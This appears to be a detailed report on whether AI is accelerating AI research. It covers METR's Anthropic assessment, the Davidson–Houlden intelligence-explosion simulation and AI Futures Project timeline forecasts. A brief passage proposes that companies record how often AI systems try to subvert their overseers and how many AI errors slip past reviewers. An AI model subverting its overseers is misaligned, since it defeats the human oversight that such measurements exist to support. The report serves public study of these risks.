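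Anthropic may also train its models on work that resembles its internal benchmarks. This would raise their scores, but it would create a false appearance of acceleration only if the company did more of it over time. A steady amount would raise the whole trend line without changing its slope. The amount has quite possibly grown, since reinforcement learning is now so important. METR could guard against this by using evidence other than benchmark scores, and says that it did, but much of that evidence is redacted.

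When METR included models from other developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic used to be further behind. A company that starts the year four points behind the best model and ends it with the best one has gained four points more than the frontier has, and some of that gain may come from copying what others had already found. Another possible reason is that AI helps Anthropic more than it helps competitors, because Anthropic's internal models are better or its staff use them more. The 1.4 figure is probably the better guide to AI progress as a whole, while the 1.9 figure is more useful for judging what is possible inside one company.

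Combined revenue can grow at a faster rate even if no company's growth speeds up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger share of the total.

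### Discoveries outside the laboratories

If AI speeds up research, public records of discoveries should eventually show it. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush collected as many of these records as they could for METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026). They found that the rate of discovery had risen sharply in cybersecurity and somewhat in mathematics, but not clearly in algorithms. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, so some errors probably remain.

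The increase in cybersecurity is easy to see in the number of security flaws that projects disclosed:

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 so far | Of these, linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) | 15 |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) | 26 |

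These counts probably exaggerate the gain in useful discoveries. Twelve of the 15 AI-linked flaws in cURL were low-severity, compared with ten of the other 21. The number of recorded flaws that attackers have exploited grew much more slowly, although attacks often come months after disclosure. Among Microsoft's flaws, projects and researchers credited AI with so few that much of the rise could be due to people searching harder.

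The number of new combinatorics papers on a leading preprint site roughly doubled between January and July 2026, but more papers don't necessarily mean more important results, so Cunningham and Rush also looked at well-known lists of open problems. AI helped solve three problems from these lists in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, to which Levent Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample. Cunningham and Rush considered this weak evidence because the lists are short and solutions are rare.

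The results for algorithms matter most for a software-only intelligence explosion. None of the seven records showed a clear acceleration. The time needed to train NanoGPT to a fixed level of performance fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, but AI was credited in only five of the contributions, and these made up a fairly small share of the gain. On CIFAR-10, a small image-recognition task, an AI system cut the record training time by about 23%, which is not unusual historically. The chess program Stockfish kept improving by about 50 rating points a year, with one minor change credited to a language model.

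Some of these records are poor tests. The Gurobi optimisation software has one major release a year, so any gains from 2026 might not have appeared yet, and a mathematical limit on fast matrix multiplication may be close to its best possible value. NanoGPT is a better test, and its progress stalled between January and August 2025 but has been regular since September. Cunningham and Rush think this regular progress could be partly due to AI use that contributors did not mention.

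Several explanations could reconcile the flat public record with a doubled pace at Anthropic. People may have spent much more on using AI to find security flaws than on using it to improve chess programs. Companies also keep their best algorithms secret, and Anthropic deliberately limits how much its public models help develop advanced language models. Or AI may be speeding up the work that raises benchmark scores, such as producing training tasks, more than it speeds up work on algorithms.

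Improving one algorithm may have little effect on total training time. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system made an important calculation in training Gemini models 23% faster, but this shortened training by only 1%. OpenAI reported a more useful gain. It said that a process its GPT-5.6 Sol model launched and monitored made a model over 15% more efficient at producing text.

The discovery study covers only public results up to August, so it does not contradict METR's finding. But it makes it harder to treat Anthropic's benchmark scores as a sign that AI is accelerating algorithmic research everywhere. Outsiders can't test the most convenient explanation for the discrepancy, which is secrecy.

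### What companies could publish

More regular data would make a single confidential assessment less important. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far companies have automated AI research and the effects of that automation. They recommend combining the measures because each can mislead by itself.

Some measurements would help answer the questions METR had to settle by judgement. The number of researchers over time would show how much of the acceleration could come from hiring. Records of how researchers spend their time would be better evidence than a poll about how much faster they feel. A breakdown of computing power would show whether a company is running fewer experiments to run more AI researchers, and the share of research spending that goes to equipment would show whether AI is replacing staff. Chan and colleagues consider headcount, compute and spending relatively easy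 for companies to track.

They also want companies to compare AI's help with safety research to its help with making models more capable. Staff surveys and tests on research tasks could give an early indication. Randomised trials like METR's would be more reliable but take much more effort, and many researchers might now refuse to take part.

Other measures concern oversight, or how well people understand and control the research. Companies could record which important decisions they leave to AI, what their systems have permission to do, how many AI mistakes get past reviewers, and how often AI systems try to subvert the people in charge. If companies gave AI more important decisions while finding more defects in its work, Chan and colleagues would consider that a serious warning, regardless of any change in the pace of progress.

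Anthropic already publishes more than it has to. Mowshowitz credits the August report with revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information (*Anthropic Risk Report*). But companies will not want to publish figures that could help a competitor, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and publish totals for the whole industry. They also suggest that independent researchers estimate headcounts and computing power from public sources, and design time-tracking tools and better surveys for companies to use.

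If one company accelerated rapidly while the others progressed normally, totals would hide it, as the fall from 1.9 to 1.4 shows. To detect the acceleration, outsiders would still need the company's individual figures, including the scores of its unreleased models and the dates when staff began using those models.

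## Simulating progress after research is automated

METR's figures for Anthropic describe a company where people still choose the projects and check much of the work. Researchers use takeoff models to estimate how much progress would follow, and how fast, if AI could do all AI research. These estimates don't depend on when AI gets that far, or on whether it ever does.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) provided the basis for this approach. It defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was that training the second kind of AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first. With human effort alone, that increase would take about eight years. When the simulation included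 AI's help with software, chips and the wider economy, along with uncertainty about all the inputs, the median takeoff time was about three years. A tenth of the runs took less than 0.8 years and a tenth took more than 12.5. Davidson also guessed that superintelligence would follow within another year, because AI would increase the effort going into software research more than tenfold.

### The starting point

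In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson and Houlden simulated what happens after AI takes over AI research. The simulation starts when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies its research labour by 900. From then on, nobody pauses the work to understand it, check its safety or assess the legal risks. The company's stock of chips stays the same, so all further progress comes from software.

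The simulation counts software as doubling when it improves enough to help research as much as having twice as many copies of the AI would. One doubling of training efficiency counts as roughly two doublings of software, because a company can use the gain to train a more capable model as well as to run more copies. Davidson and Houlden assume that software had recently been doubling every three months and accounted for half of all AI progress. A normal year of AI progress therefore equals eight doublings of software, four from software itself and four from growing compute.

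The user of the model has to supply four numbers:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2x | 8x | 32x |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit of software, in years of progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

### Where the inputs come from

The initial speedup is how many times faster software progress is just after full automation than it was between 2020 and 2024. Five AI researchers estimated how much the 900-fold increase in labour would speed up AI progress overall. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of five. A fivefold overall speedup is equivalent to making software progress ten times as fast with chips held fixed. When they estimated each source of the speedup separately, such as fewer bugs or smaller experiments,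 their answers were nearly three times as high.

Other methods also gave high figures. AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, thought a tenfold cut in compute would make them 40% slower, which implies a speedup of about 21 times. In a simple formula, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress 2.8 times and having them think 30 times as fast speeds it up another 5.5 times, for a combined speedup of about 15 times.

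Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median speedup of eight, partly because earlier AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements. The bottom of their range now looks too low. If METR is right about Anthropic, software there is already progressing two to three times as fast as before, so a speedup of two at full automation would bring little or no further gain. The comparison is rough because the two baselines cover different years.

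For r, they adjust Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition much as Forethought did in its earlier analysis. They also lower it because research will have become harder by the time of full automation, which gives a median of 1.2. The bounds are simply a third of that and three times that.

The estimate of the distance to the limit has the weakest support. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 calculations in 30 years of learning, and assume that training the first AI to automate all the research takes 10^28. People would then learn about 10,000 times as efficiently as this AI. To allow for uncertainty, Davidson and Houlden use a range of 100 to a million for this factor.

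They then estimate how much better than the brain a learning system could be. By their count, a person takes in a billion pieces of data in 30 years, but has about 100 trillion connections between brain cells. Developers would normally train a language model with that many parameters on about two million times as much data. Removing this shortage of data might make learning 10 to 100,000 times as efficient, and better teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300. With several similar guesses, such as the gain from better communication between AI systems, the total is between 10^4 and 10^14. They lower the top of this range to 10^10 because it seemed extreme and some of the gains may overlap.

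Together, the two gaps leave room for software to become between 10^6 and 10^16 times as efficient at training. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. But nothing in the argument rules out better teaching material being worth a factor of 3,000 instead of 300. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that much of this is guesswork.

The last input, p, is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when parallel labour doubles. If p is 0.3, doubling the labour makes progress 1.23 times as fast. The 0.3 comes from multiplying a λ of 0.6, which allows for duplicated work, by one half, the weight given to labour relative to experiment compute. Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence for the 0.6.

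### One run, doubling by doubling

The simulation repeats two calculations each time software doubles:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

next r = current r − (starting r / number of doublings to the limit)

If r is above one, the exponent is negative and the next doubling takes less time. But r falls by the same amount with every doubling, so progress speeds up until r drops below one, then slows down. The run ends when r reaches zero and software can improve no further. The steady fall in r is only an assumption, and real returns could stay high for longer or collapse sooner.

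With every input at its median, the first doubling takes three months divided by eight, or 11.4 days. The limit is 11 years of overall progress away, or 88 doublings of software, so r falls by 1.2/88, or about 0.014, each time. The first exponent is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1) = −0.05. Since 2^(−0.05) is about 0.966, the second doubling takes 3.4% less time than the first, or 11.0 days. The run continues like this:

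| Doubling | r at its start | Days it takes | Total days | Software compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.20 | 11.4 | 11 | 2x |
| 2nd | 1.19 | 11.0 | 22 | 4x |
| 3rd | 1.17 | 10.7 | 33 | 8x |
| 4th | 1.16 | 10.3 | 43 | 16x |
| 15th | 1.01 | 8.6 | 144 | about 33,000x |
| 24th | 0.89 | 9.4 | 224 | about 17 million x |
| 35th | 0.74 | 15.8 | 357 | about 34 billion x |

On the first day, software improves eight times as fast as it did before automation. The feedback loop raises this to a peak of 10.7 times just under five months in, only about a third faster than on the first day. The company reaches three years of overall progress (24 doublings) after about seven months and 4.4 years by the end of the first year, when software is improving more slowly than it was on the first day.

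### The chance of several years' progress in one

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation repeatedly with random values from the four ranges. The results give the chance of reaching a certain amount of overall progress, at the recent rate, within a year or four months:

| Overall progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

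They round the one-year figures to 60% and 20% and call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation". They are more confident that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been, and might be more than ten times as fast. They don't expect it to be 30 times as fast unless researchers find a fundamentally new approach to AI, because 30 years of progress would require a 10^30-fold increase in effective compute.

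About three years passed between GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, and the first version of ChatGPT, and about three more between ChatGPT and o3, OpenAI's reasoning model from 2025. If AI that already matched human researchers improved by a similar amount, it would probably be well beyond the best people in many fields.

Six years of progress would be a roughly millionfold increase in effective compute. Greenblatt estimates that this might let a company run 1,000 times as many copies, with each copy four times as fast and significantly more capable. A company that started with 30,000 AI researchers thinking 30 times as fast as people would end up with 30 million thinking 120 times as fast as people.

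This forecast falls between two older positions. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought AI could plausibly go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks. In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that a software-only intelligence explosion would increase efficiency more than about tenfold. In the forecast's median run, the gains take months but are far larger than tenfold.

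### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time and leaving the others at their medians shows which of them matter. The table gives the years of overall progress that the company makes in the first year:

| Input changed | At its low value | At its median | At its high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup | 1.1 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Returns to software research, r | 1.0 | 4.4 | 11 |
| Distance to the limit | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
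| Gain from parallel labour, p | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

The returns to research make the largest difference. If r starts at 3.6, the company makes ten years of progress in under three months and reaches the limit of software within a year. If r starts at 0.4, the eightfold speedup fades so quickly that the company makes only one year of progress in a year, the same as it would have made at the old pace with a growing supply of chips.

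Whether the company makes three years of progress in one year depends nearly as much on the initial speedup as on r. With a speedup of two, even the median r produces hardly more progress than a normal year. Better evidence about either input would therefore improve the forecast more than a more sophisticated model would.

The distance to the limit has little effect on the typical run but a large effect on the chance of extreme ones. In about two fifths of the runs, the limit is less than ten years of progress away, so ten years of progress is impossible. About 30% of the remaining runs make ten years of progress in one year. The overall 18% chance therefore depends heavily on guesses about how far learning could improve beyond the human brain.

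### What the model leaves out

Keeping the stock of chips fixed makes the estimates too low. If compute accounted for half of recent progress and kept growing at the same rate, it would directly add half a year of progress to each year. The median run would then show 4.9 years of progress in the first year, and more if the company used some of the new chips for experiments or to run more AI researchers.

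Most of the other omissions bias the estimates upward. The model assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between labour and experiment compute, so more labour always speeds up progress. If the two are complements, and software progress can reach at most four times today's pace, overall progress on fixed chips could be at most twice as fast as it has been, and three years of progress in one year would be impossible. This omission could change the results more than any other, although getting more useful experiments from the same chips would raise the ceiling.

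The main version also has no separate delay for training new models. In a variant, the company halves the length of its training runs each time software progress doubles in speed, and lengthens them again as progress slows. This changed the probabilities by no more than two percentage points, but the variant assumes that training runs are short enough to keep up at the start. An earlier Forethought simulation that started with 100-day runs found a much longer delay.

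The model allows for duplicated work but sets no limit on how many AI researchers can work usefully at once. Trammell's argument suggests there is such a limit, which would make the simulated progress too fast. For example, if the company could find useful work for only three of every 30 copies, the 15-fold speedup from the simple formula would fall by half.

Gaps in automation would have a similar effect. If people still had to do 5% of the research at their usual speed, and AI couldn't work around that part, the 900-fold increase in labour would be equivalent to less than a 20-fold increase, by Amdahl's law. Automation will also probably arrive gradually, and AI that does part of the research will use up some of the easy improvements before the point where the simulation starts. Davidson and Houlden say their broad conclusion still holds in another variant, where AI at first makes software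 progress only 10% faster and its contribution then grows until it can do all the research.

The simulation doesn't treat data as a separate input either, although current AI models need a great deal of it. Forethought later examined possible data shortages and doubted that any would stop an acceleration. Even so, a company might have to use much of its compute to produce good data, which would make progress slower than in the simulation. The simulation also leaves out the discovery of a fundamentally better kind of AI and the possibility that current methods stop working soon after full automation, so it probably underestimates the chance of very fast and very slow outcomes.

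### What forecasters expected in 2025

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot study, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, on what people expected from accelerated AI research. The participants were eight people with experience of AI research or of forecasting AI progress, and ten "superforecasters", who had earned that title by predicting accurately in forecasting tournaments or on a forecasting site. They estimated the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would be a threefold acceleration.

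Under the question's definition of effective compute, developers would have about three months to adapt older algorithms to more computing power. No single benchmark covers such different models, so a hypothetical panel of experts would judge whether two models performed equally well by comparing the models' economic value.

The median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely. They thought improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools and fine-tuning, were the most likely to speed up.

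METR also asked how certain evidence would change these forecasts. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians would be 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. The two groups would nearly agree, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. Success on day-long research tasks would make little difference, since many participants already expected AI to master them by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the study thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

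That last expert forecast is close to the simulation's 57% chance of at least three years of progress in one year. The two agree only loosely, because the experts considered a two-year period before 2029 in which compute could grow. The 20% and 8% forecasts don't contradict the simulation, since they include the chance that AI would not automate the research in time.

The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. The study asked about four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling or halving in a single year and disasters on the scale of COVID. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The experts generally assumed that such an acceleration would mean AI could do nearly any intellectual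 work, and that this would then transform energy use. The superforecasters were divided on whether the acceleration would imply such capable AI, and they expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent the change in energy use.

There were only 18 participants, so replacing one or two of them could have moved the medians considerably. On some questions, individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and some participants seem to have interpreted the definitions differently. The experts were not a representative sample of AI researchers. The results are therefore better evidence of what a few well-informed people believed in mid-2025 than of what was likely to happen.

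Later evidence suggests such forecasts may have underestimated AI's abilities. In a late-2025 survey described in Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed. But forecasters who underestimate benchmark scores could still be right about how much AI speeds up research. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled by October 2026 is more directly relevant, though it covers only one company and is less than the threefold acceleration in the study.

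## Forecasting the path to automated research

Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts when AI takes over AI research. Estimating when that will happen also requires modelling the years before it, when AI does only part of the work but speeds up progress towards automating the rest. The best-known attempt is the AI Futures Model, from the AI Futures Project, the small group that published the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. The group's forecasts have since moved by years in both directions.

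The model has three main milestones. An Automated Coder is AI that a leading company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI, so it needs good judgement as well as coding skill. Top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

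### How partial automation speeds up the rest

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers the whole path from today's coding agents to superintelligence. It does so with a loop that repeats at every time step:

1. Effective compute determines how capable AI is.
2. More capable AI can do a larger share of coding tasks, which increases the total amount of coding labour.
3. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments a company can run.
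4. Research taste determines how much progress the company gets from each experiment.
5. That progress makes software more efficient, by an amount that shrinks as ideas get harder to find. Multiplying the new efficiency by training compute gives the new effective compute.

Research output is the number of experiments multiplied by the average value of each, so gains in the two multiply. If AI's coding lets a company run 20% more experiments and its advice makes each one 10% more useful, research output rises by 32%. Software then improves sooner, and the next model can do more of the coding.

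*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) converts effective compute into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that every tenfold increase adds the same number of points. In August it put the best models at 161 points, rising by 15 a year. It models the share of coding tasks that AI can do as an S-shaped curve. The curve's upper limit is slightly above 100%, because a curve that only approached 100% would always leave some important coding tasks that AI couldn't do.

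The model measures AI's research taste in standard deviations of taste among human researchers. In August, Eli Lifland assumed AI gains 2.3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, Brendan Halstead assumed 2.69 and Daniel Kokotajlo assumed 3. If taste follows a bell curve, AI that starts level with the median researcher would be better than about 98.9% of researchers after one such year at Lifland's rate, and 99.9% at Kokotajlo's. All three thought a top researcher's taste is worth roughly four times as much as the median researcher's.

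These rates matter a great deal for takeoff because research taste is the main thing left to automate once AI does all the coding. They are hard to check because the few tests of research taste have given mixed results.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

The August update also includes a version of the forecast that needs only three numbers. Coding uplift is 1 when AI makes no difference, so AI's contribution is the uplift minus one. If that contribution doubles every d months, the time until AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone is

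months = d × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

where U₀ is today's coding uplift and U₁ is the uplift at the milestone. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. AI's contribution therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028.

The date depends heavily on the first two numbers:

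| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | July 2028 | May 2029 |
| 2x | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4x | May 2027 | September 2027 |

METR estimated an uplift of 1.2 for returning developers in its second trial, while Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in the spring. The two-year range in the table therefore comes almost entirely from disagreement about what AI is doing now and how fast that is changing. The uplift at the milestone matters less. The full model implies an uplift of 32 rather than 20 in the typical case, but using 32 with Kokotajlo's other numbers delays the date by less than four months.

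The doubling time comes from Anthropic's staff surveys. On the forecasters' reading, coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so AI's contribution (the uplift minus one) grew from 0.25 to 3. That is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. But the second survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above the trend for Anthropic's earlier models. Lifland and colleagues corrected for this by treating Mythos as if it had come out when the trend would have reached its score, which lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought the true doubling time was longer.

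Lifland and colleagues argue that exaggeration by staff shouldn't affect the doubling time much unless it has been getting worse. But the calculation subtracts one from each answer, so even constant exaggeration can matter a lot. If staff overstated their total speed by a quarter both times, the true uplift rose from 1 to 3.2. AI would then have contributed nothing at the start, and the doubling time would be undefined. A higher starting figure, on the other hand, lengthens the doubling time. Anthropic's August 2025 survey found an average gain of 50%, and starting from an uplift of 1.5 instead of 1.25, with the same correction for Mythos, gives a doubling time of nearly five months. Kokotajlo's estimate of five months is therefore defensible even if we take the surveys at face value.

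### From *AI 2027* to a later date

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later because their range had a long tail of slow scenarios. The forecasting model behind the scenario gave December 2028 for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger version of the Automated Coder. Lifland put the median at 2030 to allow for unknown errors in that model.

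The AI Futures Model replaced the *AI 2027* timelines model in December 2025 and put full coding automation three to five years later. Much of the change came from a new assumption about how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. Suppose people would need ten years to reach a milestone without AI. If AI makes progress twice as fast on average along the way, they reach it in five years. If the average speedup is only 1.25, they need eight. Early in the *AI 2027* scenario, AI helps OpenBrain make algorithmic progress in a week that would otherwise take a week and a half.

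In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each measurable prediction in the group's scenario with what had happened and found that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the 21 months from the scenario's publication to the start of 2027 would take 32 months, and the takeoff it set in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the takeoff to come later still without AI's help, because they thought that companies' computing power and staff would grow more slowly.

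The 65% is an average across categories. The average across individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought these were worse guides. More data raised their overall estimate to about 75% in July and 70% to 90% in August. The group's biggest error was about public attention to AI, although it wondered whether the survey it had chosen was a good measure. AI's contribution to research also grew much more slowly, relative to the scenario, than most other measures did, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. In the scenario, China had also concentrated its AI companies' work and computing power in one national effort by mid-2026, but this hadn't happened.

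Naam also compared the scenario with the data from inside OpenAI and Google, which matched it much less closely. The scenario's task lengths at 80% success were 111 and 114 times as long as those in the data. As with the ratios for METR's horizons, part of the gap arises because real requests are messier than benchmark tasks, so it overstates how far off the scenario's predictions were.

### Two updates in 2026

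By April 2026 the forecasts were moving earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The forecasting model then still used METR's time horizons to set how capable an Automated Coder had to be. Because METR had improved its measurements and new AI models had continued the faster trend that began in 2024, Kokotajlo shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5.

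Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years of human work to one. Suppose the horizon is one hour today and a working year is 2,000 hours. Reaching three years would take about 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate. Reaching one year would take 11 doublings, or 44 months at the new rate. The lower requirement accounts for a little over six months of the difference, and it rests on a judgement about one model rather than a measurement. Kokotajlo's actual median moved by about a year and a half, since the full forecasting model doesn't assume a constant doubling time.

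No one knows which time horizon would be enough to replace a company's engineers, or whether any finite horizon would. In August the group therefore added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on the rise in coding uplift and the other on revenue. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the capabilities index, so the forecasters guessed how much a leading AI company would be earning when it reached the milestone and converted that figure into an index score.

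The same update added time for retraining. Earlier versions let every software improvement take effect immediately, but the new one simulates the leading company's training runs, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. In a personal forecast, Halstead also set a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and TED-AI in a quarter of the simulated futures, to allow for delays that nobody had thought to include.

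These were the three forecasters' dates for the Automated Coder after the August update, assuming that companies go as fast as the technology allows:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

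The forecasters use the same model, and their early dates are close together, but their late dates are 40 years apart. The dates differ because the forecasters put different numbers into the model and trust its results to different degrees. Halstead, for example, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and cut it to 60%.

### The November surprise

Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI alone was speeding up overall progress to about 1.7 times its past rate. In the August model, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets.

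The group also reran an approximation of its old scenario. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, *AI 2027* doesn't reach a 1.7-fold speedup until about April 2027. So AI's contribution to research seemed well behind the scenario in August but about five months ahead of it in November. It can't have changed that much in under three months, so either the August estimate was too low or METR's is too high.

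All the update's authors now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance before 2029, and the others had expected it later. They also give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to reach these conclusions:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
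|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match METR's figure | February 2027 |
| Research taste, at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Research uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its tasks | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

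The earliest date comes from running the full model many times with different inputs and discarding every run in which AI's speedup in November 2026 doesn't match METR's. In the remaining runs, AI typically has the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. If a year of progress at the 2025 pace improves taste by three standard deviations, and progress is twice that fast, AI would need about six more months to reach a level that only one researcher in 700 reaches. This helps explain why the median run arrives at a Superhuman AI Researcher in February 2027.

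The date moves later if the runs must also show a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, because the runs that reach 1.7 by November usually start lower than that and so grow faster. Even a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, since it means AI's contribution doubled about every 3.3 months.

The taste extrapolation is a simplified version of the same model that assumes progress stays at its recent speed. It gives July 2027 with central values for the inputs, or September 2027 after allowing for uncertainty in them. A pace of progress that has already doubled is therefore enough to produce the 2027 forecast without an earlier intelligence explosion, provided that research taste keeps rising with general ability.

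The next method in the table extends a trend in which each new point on the capabilities index seems to add more to research speed than the last. This gives December 2027 if staff have reported their gains accurately. If AI contributed almost nothing a year ago, the trend must be steeper and gives July. The method based on automation levels uses an Anthropic graph of the percentage of research and development tasks at each level over time. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in around a year, but it assumes that a software-only singularity happens, so it can't be evidence that one will.

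The latest date comes from assuming that the labour uplift reported by Anthropic's staff keeps growing exponentially. Lifland and colleagues think exponential growth may be too slow, because it leaves out the effect of automation on progress itself, but they also think the reported uplift may be too high.

### Why the model was wrong

Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the August error in both the model's inputs and its structure, but came to no strong conclusion. One possibility, suggested by the runs that match METR's figure, is that AI acquired research taste sooner than the forecasters expected. P-Zero's result fits this explanation better than *TASTE*'s results do.

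The other assumption that could easily be wrong is the one that made the December forecast so late. If partial automation helps research more than the model allows, a large speedup can arrive well before AI can do all the coding. The speedup would then be weaker evidence that a Superhuman AI Researcher is close, because AI could be achieving it without much research taste. Discarding the runs that don't match METR's figure can't show whether this is so, because it only selects among the futures the model can produce. If the model's structure is wrong, the remaining runs may match the evidence for the wrong reason.

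It also matters how firmly we believe the 1.7, which combines two rough estimates by METR. 凤凰网 notes that METR distinguishes between the rise in benchmark scores, which has a public curve, and the 1.7, which has much less public evidence behind it. Someone who had given a speedup of at least 1.7 a 4% chance should raise that to 50% only if METR's evidence was 24 times as likely with such a speedup as without one. Forecasters who never fully trusted the model would need less evidence, and Lifland and Halstead had both said they didn't fully trust it.

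### How far the methods are independent

Most of the six methods point to 2027, but their agreement is weaker support for that date than agreement between independent methods would be, because they share much of their evidence. The full model and the taste extrapolation both depend on METR's assessment of Anthropic's progress. The two methods that use uplift depend on reports from Anthropic's staff, on METR's figure or on both, and the automation data also come from Anthropic. If Anthropic is unusual, or if its benchmarks exaggerate its progress, most of the dates in the table are too early for the same reason.

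Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year starts from the same METR report, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on a draft, so it isn't independent confirmation either.

In the August update, agreement between forecasting methods was a poor guide to how wrong they could all be. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, coding uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, and this made him slightly more confident. But he had supplied the inputs for all three. The update acknowledges that the forecasters might have leaned towards numbers that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before choosing its inputs. Three months later, a speedup that the combined model had given less than a 4% chance seemed to have happened.

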